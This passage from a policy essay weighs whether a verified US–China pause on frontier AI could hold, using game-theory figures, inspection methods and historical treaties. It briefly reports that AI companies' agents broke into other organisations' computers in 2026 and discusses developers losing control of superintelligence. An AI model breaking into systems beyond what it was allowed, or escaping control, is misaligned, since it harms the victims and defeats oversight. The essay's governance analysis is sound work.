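| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5, which equals the whole gain from restraint. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would prefer racing to a monitored pause.

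If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would stay worthwhile until the window shrank to 3.45 months. Gan's 36-month pause would then hold until at least month 31.8, after which a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart and the model no longer applies. In a longer pause the window would keep shrinking, and Gan's equations imply that it would reach 3.45 months after about three years. Plan A's pause lasts five years, although it starts when AI is more advanced than in Gan's.

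The pause holds only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after detecting cheating. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, restraint becomes safer and the pause holds until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. A pause with such a follower could not begin at the original price of monitoring.

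A large lead gives the leading country time to respond to cheating, but also less reason to want a deal. If China catches up, the United States may want a deal more but find it harder to enforce.

The direct way to stop the window from shrinking is to stop adding chips. Plan A instead has both countries build more data centres, partly to support safety research. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if the deal then broke down, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. He adds that this is a small drawback for anyone who thinks the present course almost certainly ends in disaster, but a large one for anyone who puts the danger at 10 per cent.

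### What the model leaves out

The price of monitoring in the model covers only resources, such as staff and equipment. It excludes Coe and Vaynman's security cost, the harm a country suffers because of what inspectors learn. Even a moderate security cost of 0.5 for each country would leave only 1.0 of the gain to pay for monitoring, and the pause would fail just before month 6.

In the model, every detection is also correct and both countries accept it, but real monitors make mistakes. If they checked 500 data centres a month and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand, they would raise a false alarm every two months, while the monitoring in Gan's example would take 31 months on average to find a real cheat. Governments would soon learn to ignore the alarms, or would restart the race because of a false one.

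In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after a year. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Being overtaken therefore might not be a defeat, although the model treats it as one. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

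The result also depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. The payoffs are based on smaller risks than the rest of Gan's scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would make the threat credible after about six months, but the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous than in the scenario, restraint gains so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

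Finally, the model includes only two governments. It leaves out the companies each would have to control and any third country that might catch up. It also covers only a single decision about whether to keep the pause. Regular renewals might help, because a country that cheated would also lose the benefits of future cooperation.

### What inspectors could check

Governments can gather evidence in roughly three ways. They can watch from outside, send inspectors, or build monitoring into the chips themselves.

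Monitoring from outside works best for chips and large data centres. Chipmakers' sales records show who bought advanced chips. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is visible to satellites. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

The remaining 1.5 per cent of China's computing power would equal about 25,000 H100 chips, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate for the end of 2026. A project that gathered them in one place could perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about half a day. That would break the treaty but not produce a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

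That estimate depends on how much the project could learn from others. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, yet it catches up within a year because it learns so much from the leader. Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms would make cheating by companies easier to notice but would also give a secret project more to learn from. In the simple example above, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

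Inspectors on site could count chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Under the draft treaty, a developer would submit its code, data and an estimated number of operations before a large training run. Inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods, and could ask for copies of the model during training. But these records show what the developer says it ran, so inspectors would still need a way to check the records against what the chips did. Alexander thinks equipment to do this could be ready in one to two years. The AI Futures Project accepts that Plan A would be riskier and more expensive if the equipment took longer.

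Chips that reported their own use would reduce the need for inspectors to visit. Scher and colleagues consider this technology immature and note that an owner could decline to install the necessary software on a chip whose location nobody else knew, so they want inspectors to have physical access at first. Monitoring built into chips would supplement an inventory of chips but could not replace it.

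Research is the hardest activity to check, because a new idea may leave no trace outside a few people's notes. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Informants can be effective. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and under Gan's assumptions the two countries would have a year at most.

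### Whether better monitoring helps

In Gan's model, better monitoring always makes a pause easier because the monitors learn only whether someone is cheating. Daley, whose work on the biological weapons ban emphasised how hard it is to prove that a country has no weapons programme, argues that better monitoring can instead make agreement harder. As instruments improve, a country has more to lose by letting them in. An instrument that can detect a forbidden training run may also reveal how a company trains its permitted models, who its customers are, and what its country's armed forces use AI for.

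*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to the readable text of most AI use. Only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody kept their data. The critic argues that governments could watch almost everything in an economy that ran on AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips offered this privacy, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

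Supporters of verification can answer Daley by designing inspections to reveal less. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would read sensitive code and data on site, a system would log what they looked at, and they could not remove storage devices. Ideally, an instrument would report only whether a data centre had stayed within its limits. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed something similar for nuclear material. The equipment measured secret components behind an electronic barrier and displayed only whether they met agreed criteria. The governments never put it into use. Such a device also has to satisfy both the host, who may fear that it leaks secrets, and the inspector, who may fear that the host has rigged it.

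An instrument can count chips, or add up the operations in a training run, without revealing what a model has learned. Limits on research methods are harder to verify, because inspectors cannot judge whether a method is new without studying it, and their list of approved methods would change as the science advanced. A pause that limited only chips and training runs would be easier to verify, but better algorithms would gradually erode it.

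### Making each other vulnerable

Plan A would use vulnerability, which Coe and Vaynman treat as a drawback of inspections, to penalise cheating. China would build its new data centres in Canada, within US military reach, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within China's. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". If it worked, it would leave less computing power for the race that Davidson fears, and cheating would bring a much heavier loss than it does in Gan's model.

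The critique on LessWrong gives several reasons to doubt the deal. Radar can detect a missile launch, so a nuclear power knows when it is under attack, but experts would have to judge whether a rival's AI had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also end the deal deliberately, because it would lose less than its rival when both countries' chips were destroyed.

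The critic mainly objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. One Plan A author replied that even this would be better than the present, when neither government can see what the other's companies are doing, and invited suggestions for improvement.

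The draft treaty sets out more procedures, but it gives each country a veto. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If the two countries disagreed, the old limit would therefore remain. If algorithms improved despite the restrictions on research, the same limit would permit more capable models every year.

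### Doubts about a shared interest

Both proposals assume that each government would rather stop together than race. Many people reject that assumption. Semafor reported that Plan A had drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly and dismiss the claim that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Under Gan's payoffs, if a government sees no risk of catastrophe, a joint pause is worth only 0.6 more to it than a race, all of it from lower costs, and cheating becomes more tempting. Deterring that government would take monitoring that cost 2.7 even at the start. The condition has to hold for both countries, so one government that doubts the danger can prevent an agreement.

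China may also doubt that it needs a deal. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree because it is behind and would otherwise fall further behind. The critique on LessWrong puts the American lead at about eight months and questions whether it will grow, or whether Chinese leaders would consider it decisive. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and a confident China may not accept such intrusive inspections to avoid a danger it does not see. The United States also has reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to strongly oppose Plan A.

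Supporters of restraint reply that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a developer in a hurry may also lose control of it, and the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent when one country races alone. If a government believed the chance was above 34 per cent, and nothing else in the model changed, successful cheating would be worth less to it than restraint, and it would need no penalty to keep the agreement.

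Each government would still need reassurance that the other would hold back. At a risk of 40 per cent, a country that raced while its rival held back would get 2.2, compared with 2.5 for mutual restraint, but a country that held back while its rival raced would get only 0.4. Each government would therefore hold back only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Counting chips and visiting data centres could provide much of that confidence, even if inspectors could not find every hidden project. Inspections could not persuade a government that the danger was real, however, and at a risk of 20 per cent they would have to deter each government from racing as well as reassure it about its rival.

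## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A verified pause would be the most demanding of the nine restraints and is the only one no government has tried. The table lists a seller as the defector under the chip controls because China never agreed to them.

| Restraint | Who is bound | Who is outside | How soon defection pays | How visible it is | Cost to the defector | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
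| Biological weapons ban | 184 states by 2022 | Israel, Egypt, Syria | Years | Hidden for 17 years | Almost none | Soviet and South African programmes; most states comply |
| Montreal Protocol | All UN members | Nobody | At once, through sales | Measurable from abroad; traced in about 6 years | Lost trade, closed factories | Emissions down over 95% |
| Scientists' pauses | Researchers, mostly by consent | Firms, armies | Months (DNA); decades (mirror life) | High if published | Grants, jobs | DNA pause held; mirror pause untested |
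| Embryo editing bans | Clinics in 75 countries | Countries without clear rules; selection in the US | At once for clinics; 20 years for states | Low if the clinic keeps quiet | Prison, licence | Three edited children known; intelligence scores on sale |
| AI developers' promises | Each company, by its own choice | Its competitors | Months | Mostly the company's own account | Reputation, lawsuits | Main promise now conditional; short pauses |
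| EU AI Act | Companies supplying the EU | Military AI, most sales elsewhere | Months | Partly, through reports | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or a ban | Some duties postponed; no fine yet |
| Chip export controls | Sellers of chips and tools | Chinese chipmakers | At once | Large shipments visible, smuggling less so | Legal penalties | Several reversals; China short of chips |
| Human control of military AI | US and China, by assurance | Most other states | At once, in battle | Almost invisible | Imitation by the enemy | Talks, no binding rule |
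| Verified US–China pause | Both countries, if they agree | Other states, at first | About a year, then less | Chips visible, research not | The rival restarts | Proposals only |

No state has yet received a formal penalty for breaking any of these restraints. The Soviet Union, which committed the largest breach, faced only private diplomatic pressure. The penalties so far have all been imposed by national authorities on people and companies. China imprisoned He Jiankui and closed illegal foam factories, and an American funding agency withdrew Martin Cline's grants.

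### Comparing the cases in pairs

The biological weapons ban and the Montreal Protocol both cover nearly every country, but outsiders took about seventeen years to prove that the Soviet programme existed and about six to trace the illegal CFC-11. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the prospect of detection after six years deters cheating if the yearly gain is no more than about 1.1 times the yearly loss from the other parties' response. If detection takes seventeen years, the gain can be no more than about a fifth of that loss.

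The two treaties also differ in their penalties, their military importance and the price of substitutes, so visibility alone may not explain the result. The responses to each discovery are more informative. Russia did not open its military laboratories to visitors after its admission, whereas China closed the illegal factories without facing any trade penalty. Exposure can therefore be enough to stop a violation when the government is not the one committing it.

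The obvious difference between mirror bacteria and embryo editing is commercial demand, since mirror bacteria have no market and investors have put tens of millions of dollars into edited embryos. But embryo editing is also possible now, while mirror life may be decades away. Embryo editing and embryo selection in the United States are a closer comparison, because they appeal to some of the same customers. Companies sell intelligence scores for embryos, which no federal law restricts, while editing has stayed in the laboratory. Safety explains part of the difference, but Preventive's search for a country that would allow editing suggests that the law matters too. Demand probably weakens professional opposition faster than a rule that clinics could lose their licences for breaking.

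Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did lasted 29 months, and the company could change it without outside consent. The European Commission needed the consent of Parliament and the member states to postpone the duties on high-risk AI, and the change took effect about eight months after the proposal. European law also changed less, since the postponed duties still have fixed starting dates. But companies can stop work faster than regulators can make them stop. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training within weeks of disclosing that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, while the Commission was still asking them questions in November.

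Chip controls deny a technology to China, while a negotiated pause would need its consent. Washington began denying chips in 2022 without needing a treaty or inspectors in China. But the controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to smuggle chips, rent them or make their own, and they don't slow American developers. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter gives a paused leader only about six more weeks before the follower catches up. A joint pause could last well over a year. This comparison is too favorable to the pause, because the controls have a four-year record of loopholes and reversals, while nobody has tried a joint pause.

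### Enhancement and AI on different schedules

A government might want enhanced children, like frontier AI, to give it more and better researchers. If it began selecting embryos in 2027, the first of those children would start work in about 2048. In the scenario behind Plan A, AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts by 2035. A government that believed this would have little strategic reason to begin an enhancement programme.

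Rivals would have about twenty years to detect and respond to an enhancement programme, but Gan gives a country at most a year to respond to secret AI development. He Jiankui's project stayed hidden for about twenty months, even though it was discovered faster than the illegal CFC-11 or the Soviet weapons. A delay that long would be too long for AI. Rivals who discovered an enhancement programme after seventeen years would still have about three years to respond, though that might not be enough to catch up.

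The long window in biotechnology restrains governments but not parents or clinics. Frontier AI puts pressure on both companies and governments, because they may lose their lead within months.

### Four ways a restraint erodes

**Secret cheating** means secretly breaking a rule that remains in force. It happened under the biological weapons ban, the Montreal Protocol, China's fertility standards and the chip controls, and it is the main danger to a verified pause. The repeated-game condition explains much of it, because the cheaters could expect a late or weak response. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off helps explain why governments tolerated such long delays. Informants have often been better than official monitors at exposing cheating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and international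 inspectors later confirmed the violation.

**Open exit** happens in public, often after a period of notice. Five countries left the mine ban because of Russia, which had never joined it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes similar pressure on Cold War treaties. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of missiles from North Korea and Iran, which were not parties. From 2007 Russia complained that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not bind China. Evidence that Russia had tested banned missiles emerged in 2012, and the United States withdrew in 2019, so that treaty involved both cheating and exit.

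The theory of self-enforcing agreements accounts for these departures if it includes everyone who can threaten a member. A member may believe that all the others are complying and still prefer to leave because an outsider threatens it. Partial restraints are therefore especially vulnerable to open exit. The state that does most to enforce an agreement can also leave. The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. As American sanctions grew, Iran reduced its compliance.

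In **revision from within**, the people entitled to change a rule change it, so there is no breach. Anthropic revised its promise, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Washington allowed chip sales that it had previously blocked. A count of violations would miss all three, as do standard game-theory models, which treat the rule as fixed. Interest-based explanations do better, since those the rule burdened either wrote it or could lobby the people who did. Chayes and Chayes explain part of the European delay, which was hard to avoid because standards were missing. Revision can also be justified, as it largely was when tests made recombinant DNA look safer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used revision to make their treaty much stronger.

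Technical change can make a rule irrelevant even while it remains in force. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically allowed because soldiers released the gas from canisters. More recently, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented them abroad, and parents began to use embryo selection for some of what they might have wanted from editing. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. Gan's model represents part of this problem as a shrinking response window. Theories based on shared beliefs help explain whether governments recognise the change and agree to update the rule.

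A rule that is hard to weaken is usually hard to update too. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention need consensus to change it, which has preserved its strict wording for half a century but has also prevented them from adding inspectors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, also works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its lists of controlled goods. The Montreal Protocol mostly avoided this problem by letting a large majority tighten the limits for everyone.

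Governments can also define a ban by purpose, as they did for biological weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. Scharre and Lamberth think such rules suit new technologies because nobody can predict their technical details. But inspectors can measure a laser's power more easily than its designer's intentions. Governments negotiating an AI pause would face the same choice. A ban on any work intended to produce superintelligence would stay relevant longer than a limit on computing operations but would be much harder to check.

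### What larger samples show

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies, 82 of which had enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis covering 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and foreign investment, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A large Z-statistic means that a study detected an effect clearly, but the effect itself may be small.

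Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the researchers found no significant overall benefit. They also looked at four design features that negotiators can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results.

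That finding supports Downs and colleagues, but it rests on few treaties. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. The comparison outside trade and finance therefore sets two treaties against 31, and those two may have worked for other reasons. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but these treaties worked with or without them, as one of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, told Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

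The researchers also defined enforcement narrowly, as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, so a rival's threat to build the same weapon would not count. Transparency should have little effect where nobody is likely to respond to what it reveals, so the result for transparency does not show that verification is useless.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to work better, and Poirier suggested that fewer than five or so was best. This is mildly encouraging for a pause between two countries. But Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the closest precedents, the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union.

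Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change what governments consider acceptable. It is also possible that governments sign after deciding to change course, in which case the studies credit the treaty with the effects of that earlier decision.

Studies linked some treaties to harm, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. The researchers suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Assurances about AI that nobody can check might likewise earn a government or company goodwill without restraining it.

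Scharre and Lamberth's survey gives a more favourable picture. They list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and rate each outcome, marking three as unknown. By a count of their ratings, 29 of the other 41 at least partly succeeded, including one with mixed results. Six failed, three were short-lived, and three collapsed after the Cold War.

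Bans on a whole weapon generally did better than rules about how to use it in war. Limits on submarine attacks collapsed, the 1980 rules on landmines failed, and the rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. A requirement to keep a human involved in each attack would also be a rule about use. Limits on building weapons in peacetime have a better record, especially between two powers. The Soviet–American missile treaties restrained both sides for years despite complicated terms, which is some reason to think a pause could also work with complicated rules.

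The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Scharre and Lamberth call the biological weapons ban generally successful with some exceptions, which is fair if one counts the states that complied. The ban looks much less successful if one counts the people making weapons, since the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands. Wasil and colleagues use the same treaty as an example of what can happen without verification.

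### Why successful agreements are a poor sample

Governments are most likely to make agreements that require them to give up little. Scharre and Lamberth's survey includes four bans on placing weapons in remote settings, covering Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and, for weapons of mass destruction, space. All four succeeded, and armies had little reason to put weapons in most of these places. The survey's three tacit restraints, such as Germany's withdrawal of its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, also succeeded, but a tacit restraint that failed would look like an ordinary arms race, so nobody would think to list it.

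An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose states could make 100 agreements, 30 easy and 70 hard, and that 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones would last. If states made all 100, 41 per cent would last. If they made only 25 easy ones and 5 hard ones, about 78 per cent would last. Someone who studied only those 30 agreements would greatly overestimate the next hard one's chance of lasting.

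Treaties can have an effect despite selection. In a dispute over whether a monetary treaty changed its members' behaviour, the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that it mainly attracted governments that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that selection is a real problem but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them later. The mine ban probably did both. Most of its members had little need for mines when they joined, but they also destroyed their stocks, which made it more expensive to return to using mines later.

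Restraints are possible even on useful weapons. Poison gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim, yet most armies have given it up. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation. They still consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban.

The nine cases have the same problem on a smaller scale. They include well-known successes and failures but not the many technologies that nobody tried to restrain, so they cannot show how often restraint works. They are also not independent, because the United States appears in nearly all of them and the hacking incidents of 2026 influenced both the companies' pauses and the European investigation. Several outcomes are still provisional, and a promise that has lasted one year is weaker evidence of durable restraint than a treaty that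 has lasted fifty.

History is a better guide to narrow limits on AI than to a general halt. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the arms agreements of 1868 to 1936 restricted particular weapons and ways of using them, but were not meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would resemble those agreements, whereas a pause in frontier AI would restrict the underlying technology. The nearest precedent for such a pause is the control of nuclear technology, but far fewer businesses depended on nuclear technology than already depend on AI.
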